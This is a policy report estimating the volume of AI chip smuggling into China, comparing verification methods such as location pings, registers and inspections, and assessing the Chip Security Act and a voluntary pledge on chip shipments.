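Epoch AI estimated the grey market by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise and reporters can call them. Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, the market would sell 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI thinks that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would bring the total number smuggled to about 146,000. Over both years, the grey-market method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

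Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to the first. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the range and raises the median. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two results are independent, but the results rely partly on the same evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the list of resale cases, and some of the $1 billion in grey-market sales that the Financial Times found in mid-2025 may have involved the same Supermicro servers that prosecutors described later. The published range is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

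A newer allegation suggests that the detection rate was low when Epoch AI made its count. In November 2026 the news site The Information reported that a network of companies linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips into China, mostly H100s and the related H200s, worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not verify the report, which Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* summarises. If the report is right, this network moved at least 200,000 H100-equivalents, depending on how many of the chips were older A100s. Epoch AI's allowance for Megaspeed was mostly for Blackwells, so the overlap may be small. But the network also bought chips from other suppliers, and some of those purchases could already be on Epoch AI's list under another name.

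The estimate also gives an observer the rate of diversion needed for the false-alarm calculation. Epoch AI's median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and at that rate about a third of the earlier test's alerts would be correct. If the observer excludes the 71 per cent held by the five American giants, diverted chips make up about 10 per cent of the rest, and nearly two-thirds of the alerts would be correct. This assumes that none of the diverted chips came from the giants' own stock, which seems safe because every known case involves smaller buyers.

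### Documents that name the chip

C4ADS looked for individual transactions in Chinese government procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were often a line or two in a large order that covered many products. A state telecommunications institute, for example, bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform".

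In a report also published that September, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the report, one Hong Kong importer handled $8.7 million of these chips in one day in March 2025, shortly before the controls tightened. Some of the largest entries lacked a weight, freight cost or insurance value, and the declared values were suspiciously round.

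At $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments come to about 450 chips. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume". The researchers could count a chip only if a document named it, so they would miss servers declared as tea or toys, as some smugglers have reportedly done. Contracts can lead to overcounting, because they can name chips that never arrive. WireScreen, a data company, found 540 requests for specific AI chips and computing equipment in Chinese military tenders from 2019 to 2025, but The Wire China notes that the tenders don't show whether any restricted items were delivered.

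The C4ADS report is still the best of these sources for taking action, because it names companies and dates that a bank or customs officer can check. It also covers Megaspeed's unclear ownership and the company's imports of $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware reported $4.6 billion worth of chips "migrating to China", which C4ADS did not claim. The import figure is also uncertain, because C4ADS gives it for Megaspeed from 2022 to 2025, while the Financial Times attributes the same sum to a Malaysian subsidiary over about a year.

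### The gap between Malaysia and China

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) uses mirror statistics, comparing the two countries' records of the same server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The remaining $3.2 billion of imports has no matching export record, as one would expect if smugglers hid servers from Malaysian customs and then declared them in China.

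Some of the usual innocent causes do not explain the gap. Freight and insurance, at 6 per cent of the goods' value, would account for only about $0.2 billion. Shipping delays would narrow the gap, because when trade is growing, the last shipments of December 2025 would appear in Malaysia's figures but not yet in China's.

Re-exports are a more plausible alternative explanation for the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures. If a Malaysian factory built a server and sold it to a dealer in Hong Kong who sent it on to Shenzhen, China would record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia has a large electronics industry, so re-exports could explain much of the mismatch. Hong Kong publishes its re-exports by origin and destination, so an observer could check. Even if re-exports did explain the mismatch, the servers could still contain banned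 chips.

China records imports by country of origin, which is also a problem for the smuggling explanation. A server built in Taiwan and shipped through Kuala Lumpur should appear in Chinese records as an import from Taiwan. It would count as Malaysian only if someone gave the last port as the origin, by mistake or on purpose. Such misreporting is fairly common, but unless the servers were built in Malaysia, it must have happened on a large scale for the smuggling explanation to be right.

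Lawful transit could also produce a gap, since goods that stay in a free trade zone may never enter Malaysia's trade figures. Smugglers use the same zones. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million in the free trade zone at the country's main airport, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). They were listed as electric components in the paperwork. If a shipment like that got through, Malaysia would either fail to record the export or record it under the wrong code, where the country's huge trade in ordinary components would hide it.

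The motives fit smuggling fairly well. Like the dealers who hid antiques from customs at home and declared them in New York, an exporter has reasons to avoid a Malaysian record, because it has usually promised the supplier that the servers would stay in Malaysia. The importer has less to fear from Chinese customs, though Beijing has started to discourage purchases of American chips. Malaysia only began requiring permits for these exports in 2025, so it would help to know whether the gap between Malaysian export records and Chinese import records widened then.

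The Council on Foreign Relations found a gap of only 1.3 per cent between American and Chinese figures for their total trade with each other from 2018 to 2024, whereas China's figure for servers from Malaysia is more than six times Malaysia's. This comparison makes the evidence of smuggling look stronger than it is, because gaps in different products cancel out in a national total. A fairer benchmark would be laptops traded on the same route, much as Fisman and Wei used toys, or Malaysia's server exports to Japan.

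Smuggling seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap, mainly because customs officers have caught servers leaving by this route under false descriptions. But the $3.2 billion is a poor measure of the amount smuggled, because some of it may be servers without restricted chips, and it leaves out servers that were misdescribed in both countries.

### Why the counts differ

The best-known earlier estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It gave a median of 140,000 chips diverted in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The paper modelled two routes, one through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and the other through front cloud companies that buy directly from server makers. As a check, CNAS researchers found 132 listings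 for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though they called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

The table converts the counts into chips. The figures for the Malaysian gap are based on an assumed eight chips per server and on the prices per server in the October indictment and the October seizure.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Approximate chips |
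|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Known cases, scaled up by a model | 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | Known cases and grey-market sales, scaled up | 466,000 |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | Server imports from Malaysia with no matching export | 60,000–90,000 |
| C4ADS | 2023–January 2026 | Chips named in contracts and shipping records | 500 |

The extra year accounts for much of the difference between the first two rows. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. The gap is wider in computing power, where Epoch AI's estimate is 159,000 H100-equivalents and CNAS's is 103,000, because Epoch AI assumes that fewer of the smuggled chips were old A100s, each worth about 0.3 of an H100. The mix of chips matters even more for 2025, since a B200, a Blackwell chip, is worth about 2.5 H100s. Comparing a count of chips with a count of H100-equivalents can easily make estimates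 seem to disagree when they don't.

The agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI took its grey-market method and several of its ranges from CNAS, and the newsletter ChinaTalk based its 2025 estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024. All three rely on largely the same newspaper investigations, so if the reporters overestimated the grey market, every model did too.

The Malaysian gap is a more useful check because it comes from records that customs officers in two countries kept for their own purposes. It is between an eighth and a fifth of Epoch AI's median for the same two years, which is plausible for one route among several. It would be hard to reconcile with a total near the bottom of Epoch AI's range unless Malaysia was by far the main route.

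Estimates of chip diversion are hard to rule out on the basis of physical size. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips would fill about 58,000 eight-chip servers. At a packed weight of 170 kilograms each, the servers would weigh roughly 10,000 tonnes in total, far less than Hong Kong's airport handles in a week. Moving them would take about a hundred loads for a large cargo aircraft over two years.

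### Renting the chips instead

All these estimates cover only chips that physically entered China. A Chinese company can also rent time over the internet on chips that stay abroad. Epoch AI left this out of its count because US rules generally permit it, subject to restrictions on certain uses and customers. In such cases, the shipping records are accurate and contain no breach.

In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). Most customers can use chips abroad without travelling. Asia Times reports that the New York Times found that Aivres, a Californian server maker owned by the Chinese company Inspur, had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April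 2024 and February 2026, and that Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers.

An observer who follows such a server from the factory to a Malaysian data centre will find accurate paperwork, a real building and a working machine. Only the cloud company's customer accounts and network logs show who is using it, and those are private. A data centre that appears to be renting out computing power may also no longer have the chips. When Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026, they found rows of empty racks, according to NDTV.

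Renting and smuggling chips can also substitute for each other. If a government makes renting harder, some Chinese customers will probably turn to smuggled chips, and if renting is easy, fewer will pay the grey-market price, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 to 2 times the original price. A fall in diversion could therefore mean that a control is working or that customers are renting chips in a data centre in Johor instead. Customs records can't show which. Epoch AI relied on these records to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself but not the ones it rents.

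## Ways to check where an AI chip is

Customs records describe classes of goods, but an observer can also try to trace an individual chip. Makers give each AI chip a serial number, and recent data-centre models also hold a secret cryptographic key that lets a chip prove its identity over a network. Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace the rack found in Shanghai to a buyer in Malaysia, but its records ended at delivery. The checks in this section are meant to track chips after delivery.

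Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare ten checks that officials or companies could introduce within about a year. They rate how reliably each would detect a violation, based on their own judgement rather than tests. They write with the Bureau of Industry and Security in mind, a regulator that can investigate a suspicious result and impose a penalty. An observer of a voluntary pledge can't do that, so a check that works well for the Bureau may be nearly useless to the observer.

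### Papers and serial numbers

The least intrusive check is to pick some exported chips at random and trace their paperwork from the maker to the final building. An auditor compares the licence, the invoice and the customs filing with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. Software could do much of the reading. But the auditor learns only whether the documents match, and forged documents can match too. Avellar and Grunewald give the check a low rating and expect it to catch only fairly unsophisticated smugglers.

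The auditor also needs the consent of every company whose records it checks, because US export filings are not public. Following a chip through resellers in several countries would require records from all of them, so Avellar and Grunewald would limit the check to direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries. This would leave out resellers, whose customers are harder to trace.

A register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would add an entry whenever they sold or moved a chip. An observer could then look for contradictions, such as two companies claiming the same chip, or a repair request from Shanghai for a chip registered in Johor.

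Registering new chips would be fairly easy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes tracking them from the factory, since TSMC makes nearly all of them. Chips already sold are harder to register. The paper cites Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips could be traced to an owner. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

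A register entry may also be false, and the Bureau could test it by asking to see the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by courier to a nearby American embassy or consulate, where staff would check and return them. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, and a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip with a swapped serial number. A smuggler might manage to fly one chip back from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in two days, but probably could not return fifty in that time.

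### Visits, cameras and hired auditors

Before an on-site inspection, the owner sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the delivery logs. Inspectors count the servers and read the serial numbers on a random sample. The method is well established, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly, but it is costly and intrusive. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, the Bureau has only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 checks a year on all kinds of goods.

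Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put makers' labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to stand in for machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by checking people's credentials beforehand and testing that the machines work. They can also have a running chip prove its identity with its key, which a relabeled replica can't do.

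In a video walkthrough, staff carry a camera through the site while a remote auditor tells them where to go. The auditor might have them open a particular rack or hold up a code word, because that video would be hard to record or generate in advance. The camera can also sign its footage with the time and place. This costs much less than a visit and needs less access, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it medium. The auditor can't touch anything, so a good replica might pass unless the auditor also has staff switch the server on. Fixed cameras, which nuclear inspectors use to watch stored material, have the same weakness, and someone has to install them.

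Grunewald proposes that importers hire private auditors, which could be accounting firms, testing companies or new specialists. The Bureau would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalise those that did not follow them. Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 per cent of their price. Grunewald calls the figure an upper bound, but it comes to only about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit to a secure data centre abroad.

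The average of 95 per cent may also hide large differences between sites. If auditors allot visits in proportion to the number of chips, a site holding 10,000 of the million has about a 99 per cent chance of a visit in six months, but one holding 500 has only about a 19 per cent chance, so a smuggler would do better to spread chips over many small sites. The importer pays the auditor, who may not want to lose the customer, and under a pledge there might be no regulator to withdraw the auditor's accreditation.

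### How many chips to check

An observer with a register doesn't have to check every chip. Suppose a share f of the registered chips is missing and the observer checks n of them at random. Each chip is in its place with probability 1 − f, so all n are in place with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 2 per cent of the registered chips are missing and the observer checks 150, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.98^150). If only 0.2 per cent are missing, the observer has to check about 1,500 chips for the same chance. The size of the register hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 150 checks do about as well for a million chips as for 10,000.

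This assumes that the missing chips are on the register. If an owner has written off half of them as scrap, the observer is looking for 1 per cent instead of 2, and the chance falls to 78 per cent. It falls by the same amount if replicas fool the inspector half the time. The formula doesn't cover chips that were never registered. Satellites can help find large undeclared data centres, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that they may miss sites using less than about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s.

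The observer must also draw the serial numbers at random, and the owner must not learn in advance which ones were drawn. An owner who picks the 150 chips will pick ones that are there. An owner with two sites could move chips from one to the other between visits, so the observer should check related sites on the same day.

Gaps can also have innocent causes, such as repairs. If an owner replaces 0.45 per cent of its chips in a year and nobody updates the register, a sample of 150 has about an even chance of including at least one replaced chip. A single gap is therefore a reason to ask for the repair records. With 1,500 checks, the observer would expect about 7 gaps from repairs alone and about 30 if 2 per cent of the chips were missing. It would be much harder to attribute 30 gaps to repairs.

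### Timing a signal

Delay-based location verification lets an observer check the location of any connected chip without visiting it. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

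Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 400 km of the server:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Mainland China and Hainan are about 2,000 km away at their nearest, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over ordinary fibre. A 4-millisecond reply rules them out. This holds even if the signal travels by radio or hollow fibre, at close to 300 km per millisecond, because the chip could then be at most 600 km away.

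The timing gives only a maximum distance because indirect cable routes, equipment along the way and the chip itself all add delay. A chip 150 km from the server might be at the end of a 225 km cable and take half a millisecond to sign its reply. The round trip would take 2.75 milliseconds, so the observer could conclude only that the chip was within 275 km.

Using several landmark servers narrows the area. If servers in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km apart, each get a reply from the chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of both. The two circles overlap in a strip about 90 km wide and 250 km long, across southern Malaysia and the Strait of Malacca. The observer still can't tell which building the chip is in, or even whether it is in Malaysia or on an Indonesian island in the strait.

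A slow reply is ambiguous. If the Singapore server gets a reply after 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hong Kong or in Johor behind a congested network. The observer should send many pings and keep the fastest result, because congestion can delay a reply but no signal can travel faster than light. The landmark's location also matters. The Chinese border is less than 150 km from Hanoi, so a server in Hanoi could rule out China only if the chip replied in little more than a millisecond.

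The method also can't locate a chip in a crate. The 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized at the airport in October would not have responded to pings, and neither would a lawful shipment waiting in a warehouse. An observer would learn of a diversion only when a chip failed to come online where its buyer had promised to install it.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that writing the software would cost under $1 million and running the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They rate the method highly and consider it unintrusive. The method needs the consent of the chip's designer, who supplies the software, and of the owner, who has to keep it running.

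The evidence from practice is limited. Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, Avellar and Grunewald report. Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and told Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). In November 2026 Nvidia said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Those chips make up about half a per cent of the world's leading AI chips. Their use shows that the tool runs on customers' machines, but early users had little reason to cheat it because Nvidia launched it as an optional product.

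The best way to cheat is probably to steal the key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting it the main security problem. With a copy of the key, a small device in Johor could answer the pings while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Someone who controlled a landmark server could also falsify the response times. Avellar and Grunewald add that a smuggler could make a distant chip respond faster by using dark fibre, private cable that carries no other traffic. But dark fibre can't make a chip look closer than it is, so it helps a smuggler only if the observer accepts slow replies.

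### People who know

A data centre technician may know that the racks are empty, and a forwarder's clerk may know that the servers were declared as toys. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective because they have a long record and can be used to check many kinds of claim. An observer needs a safe way for people to make contact and time to check their reports, but does not need access to the site.

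The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants, and sent it to the House. Informants whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, or $2 million to $6 million on a $20 million fine. The Bureau would have to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days of enactment and start investigating credible reports within 60 days of receiving them. Employers could not dismiss or harass employees who lawfully reported violations.

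An observer under a pledge could not offer the awards, because they depend on fines. It might still publish an address for confidential tips and protect its sources' names. Without a reward, fewer people would come forward, but fewer of them would have a financial reason to exaggerate.

### Which checks survive without enforcement powers

The table ranks the methods by how much an observer without legal powers could expect to learn from each. The order partly reflects a judgement about owners' incentives and differs from Avellar and Grunewald's ratings.

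| Method | Who has to agree | What remains without enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | The informant | Most of it, though awards and legal protection depend on national law |
| Delay-based location verification | Chip designer and owner | Most of it, if the seller makes it a condition of sale |
| Register | Makers and owners | Makers' records of first sales; later transfers depend on honesty |
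| Hired auditors | Importer and site | Audits that sellers or lenders demand |
| Video walkthrough | Site | Tours by invitation |
| On-site inspection | Site, and usually the host government | Visits by invitation |
| Export-document checks | Exporters, carriers and buyers | Papers that companies volunteer |
| Random return requests | Owner | Little, because refusing costs nothing |

Whistleblower tips come first among these methods because they don't require the suspect's consent. But observers can't control when tips arrive, and a year without any is not evidence of compliance.

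Location verification comes next because the seller can do some of a regulator's work. Nvidia can't seize a chip, but it can refuse a customer's next order. If an owner agreed to the software and then switched it off, the observer would also have a record of which chips had stopped responding and on what day. If the seller drops the requirement, the method is no stronger than a voluntary tour.

On-site inspection is much less effective without enforcement powers because inspectors, like the ship observers of 1937, depend on someone else to let them in. Under a pledge, it may be most useful for chip owners to promise in advance to allow visits, so that an observer can at least publish a refusal.

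### Objections

Data-centre owners may not want outsiders to know how many chips they have or what they use them for. This is a fair objection to inspections, but a ping doesn't show what a chip is used for, and the observer could receive only a result such as "within 400 km of Singapore". The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* suggests that a trusted third party could act as monitor between the Bureau and the companies. A full register would still be sensitive, because thieves and spies would want a list of everyone's chips and their addresses.

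A location check could also give hackers a way into the chip or hide a switch for turning it off. The software only needs to receive a number, sign it and send it back, so its designers can keep it well separated from the rest of the chip. Foreign buyers still have some reason for suspicion. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Foreign buyers might more readily accept a location check from a body that could not use it to disable chips.

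In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether tracking is possible, calling the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the account. But three weeks later Nvidia began requiring its own tool, which makes the objection hard to defend for checks that only show which country a chip is in.

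Cost is a weaker objection to pings than to visits. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September that pings were the cheapest of the main options. The cost of visits grows with the number of chips. A landmark network costs about as much for ten million chips as for one million, if its price depends mostly on how many places need a server. The Atlantic Council expects the Bureau to also need dedicated staff to respond to suspicious data and question companies and governments.

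Smugglers will tamper with any check, but they would have to defeat several at once. A smuggler with a stolen key may pass the landmark server's check but would still have no working chip to show an inspector. Replica servers may fool a hurried inspector, but they can't answer a ping. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest running pings continuously and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when the results look odd. These checks show only where a chip is, so a server in Johor that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass them all.

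### The Chip Security Act

Reports disagree about whether the US Chip Security Act would require location tracking, and both sides have some basis because lawmakers changed the bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported in December that bills before Congress would "require location trackers on some chips". But in March ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that the act did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown.

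As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required chips to have security mechanisms "that implement location verification" within 180 days. A July redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and listed inspections and company certifications among the acceptable mechanisms. Avellar and Grunewald still quote the older wording, which may explain why some accounts treat location verification as compulsory.

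The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The text closest to the final one that is public is Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the bill's Republican sponsor offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would require exported data-centre AI chips to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to countries such as China. The commerce secretary could accept any of four kinds:

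- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations, by an American company that keeps control of the chips or another reliable body, that all of them are accounted for;
- pings from a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The June text does not require location tracking, but it lets the secretary require it. The secretary could also set different rules for different regions and companies, for example pings in Malaysia and attestations elsewhere. The text does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a lock that stops a chip working outside a set area) or any physical change to hardware for location checks. The final rule would be due within a year of enactment, and the secretary could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness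 and other conditions were met.

The bill became weaker in small ways between March and June. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, under which the final rule "includes" a duty to tell the Bureau when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries. In the June text, the rule "may include" that duty. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the inspections are only "periodic", so an owner could predict them and move the evidence. The record of each chip's location and user, which an observer would most want, is optional in both versions.

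The costs to the government look small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates them at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly to pay ten more staff at the Bureau.

The Senate's version of the defence bill already included the act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the final package, the journalist Eastland reported. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bill had changed little. Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Congress still has to pass the defence package, which it has done every year for the past half century.

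## Monitoring a voluntary pledge on AI chip shipments

The Chip Security Act, if it passes, will bind only sellers subject to American export law. The closest governments have come to a joint promise about AI chips is the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States signed on 15 November 2026 with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres.

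### What the ten governments signed

The text, which Tulsa Today printed in full, is mostly definitions. The signatories call AI "super intelligence", as the Trump administration does. They define sensitive technologies as goods, software, materials and knowledge "whose theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would give somebody a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. A second definition covers critical infrastructure such as ports, power and communications networks.

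The words "illicit transfer" appear only in that definition, where they help identify which technologies are sensitive. The signatories never promise to prevent such a transfer. They affirm that safeguarding these technologies is "a shared endeavor" and reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", which leaves each government's existing rules unchanged. They name no chip, performance limit or hostile actor, and they assign nobody to report or check shipments. If a dealer in Singapore shipped servers to Shenzhen, an observer could not point to any sentence in the pledge that Singapore had broken.

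Some accounts attribute broader commitments to the signatories than the pledge contains. VOA (2026) reported that they would work together to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technologies, and Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* calls preventing unauthorised transfers a central objective. The governments may well intend this, but an observer can only hold them to what they wrote.

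They did resolve to set up working groups. Of the five proposed, the groups on supply chain cooperation, on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and on security and resilience could take up chip shipments. The other two cover pro-innovation regulation and the use of AI in key sectors. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), so something more specific could appear by mid-2027.

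Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said on 1 December that it had grown from seven signatories to 26 in less than a year, with Paraguay the latest, according to Daily Tribune's *Philippines holds final say on Clark AI hub as talks continue* (2026). Many places that chips pass through are still missing. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and Mexico were not among the 24 signatories listed in June by Asianet Newsable's *US to launch AI supply chain credentialing pilot in Panama* (2026). Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, has only endorsed the initiative's principles in a joint statement with the United States.

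### A passport for cargo

Pax Silica's most concrete plan for tracking goods is Pax Pass, a pilot scheme in Panama. The State Department (2026) invited companies to build a platform that would verify the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, using "cryptographic cargo verification" and automated risk assessment. Helberg told The National that vetted shipments would be pre-approved and processed faster. The State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) requires bidders to plan for more Pax Silica countries from the start. Malay Mail (2026) reported that in August the department was still asking Congress to commit the $50 million.

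Smuggled AI chips mostly travel by air and across Asia, so Panama is an unlikely place to find them, and a smuggler has no reason to apply for a credential. But a scheme that attracts honest shippers still helps an observer, because it leaves fewer shipments to examine. In the earlier example of 10,000 shipments with 100 diversions, if 90 per cent of the lawful shippers get credentials and no smuggler does, 990 lawful shipments and 100 diversions remain. Diversions then make up about 9 per cent of the shipments left to examine, compared with 1 per cent of all shipments. If half the smugglers get credentials by naming a false end user, the rate is about 5 per cent, and 50 diversions travel in the fast lane.

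### National rules and two summits

On the day of the signing, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a new American export rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government thinks carry a higher than normal risk of diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November and exempts chips for companies with American headquarters if the exporter files monthly reports. It therefore covers Singapore, which had just joined the declaration on protecting chips together. The UAE, another signatory, got a separate licence requirement with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

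The rule is national law and applies regardless of any pledge. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the United States also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or blacklisting, none of which observers of a pledge could threaten.

Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October that the government would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its own control list. Sending them to China without permission would then be a crime, whereas prosecutors now have to charge some other offence. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reports that Kung would not say when the measures would start.

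The United States and China have announced no agreement on chip shipments. At their September summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to continue a Board of Trade on selected issues, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA reported in mid-November that the incident channel was not yet working. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule took effect. By the Chinese account they promised more cooperation on AI, but the chip dispute remained unresolved, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. They were due to meet again in December.

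### Building a monitoring body

A pledge by the ten signatories, or any other group, could include a small monitoring body with no enforcement powers. The design below draws on the older cases, and all its numbers are invented.

Signatories need to define the goods with a technical threshold, such as the EU's score and density limits, so that the pledge applies to new chips that meet it from the day they go on sale. They also need a list of model names and server part numbers, because warehouse staff can't calculate performance density. Each shipment should be subject to the versions of the threshold and list in force on the day it leaves.

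The signatories also have to decide what counts as a breach. A total ban on shipments to China would not work, because it would forbid sales of some chips that the United States, the largest exporter, has been willing to license since January 2026. Among other conditions in the Federal Register (2026), sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the quantity shipped to American users, and an independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves. Instead of a ban, signatories could promise that no listed chip will leave their territory without a declared user and site, or in violation of the exporting country's law.

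The pledge should call for quarterly reports, which could follow the new American rule. Exporters who use that rule's exemption must report the parties to each sale and their ultimate parent companies, the final destination, any further end users, the product, its performance score, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The pledge would need the same details plus serial numbers. Transit states would report what arrived, what left, what buyers installed at named sites, and what was still in warehouses, including those in free trade zones.

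**Match the records.** Each transit state's report should balance, as in this example for one quarter.

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| In warehouses at the start | 2,000 |
| Arrived | +30,000 |
| Sent on to other countries | −12,000 |
| Installed at named sites | −17,000 |
| Should be in warehouses at the end | 3,000 |
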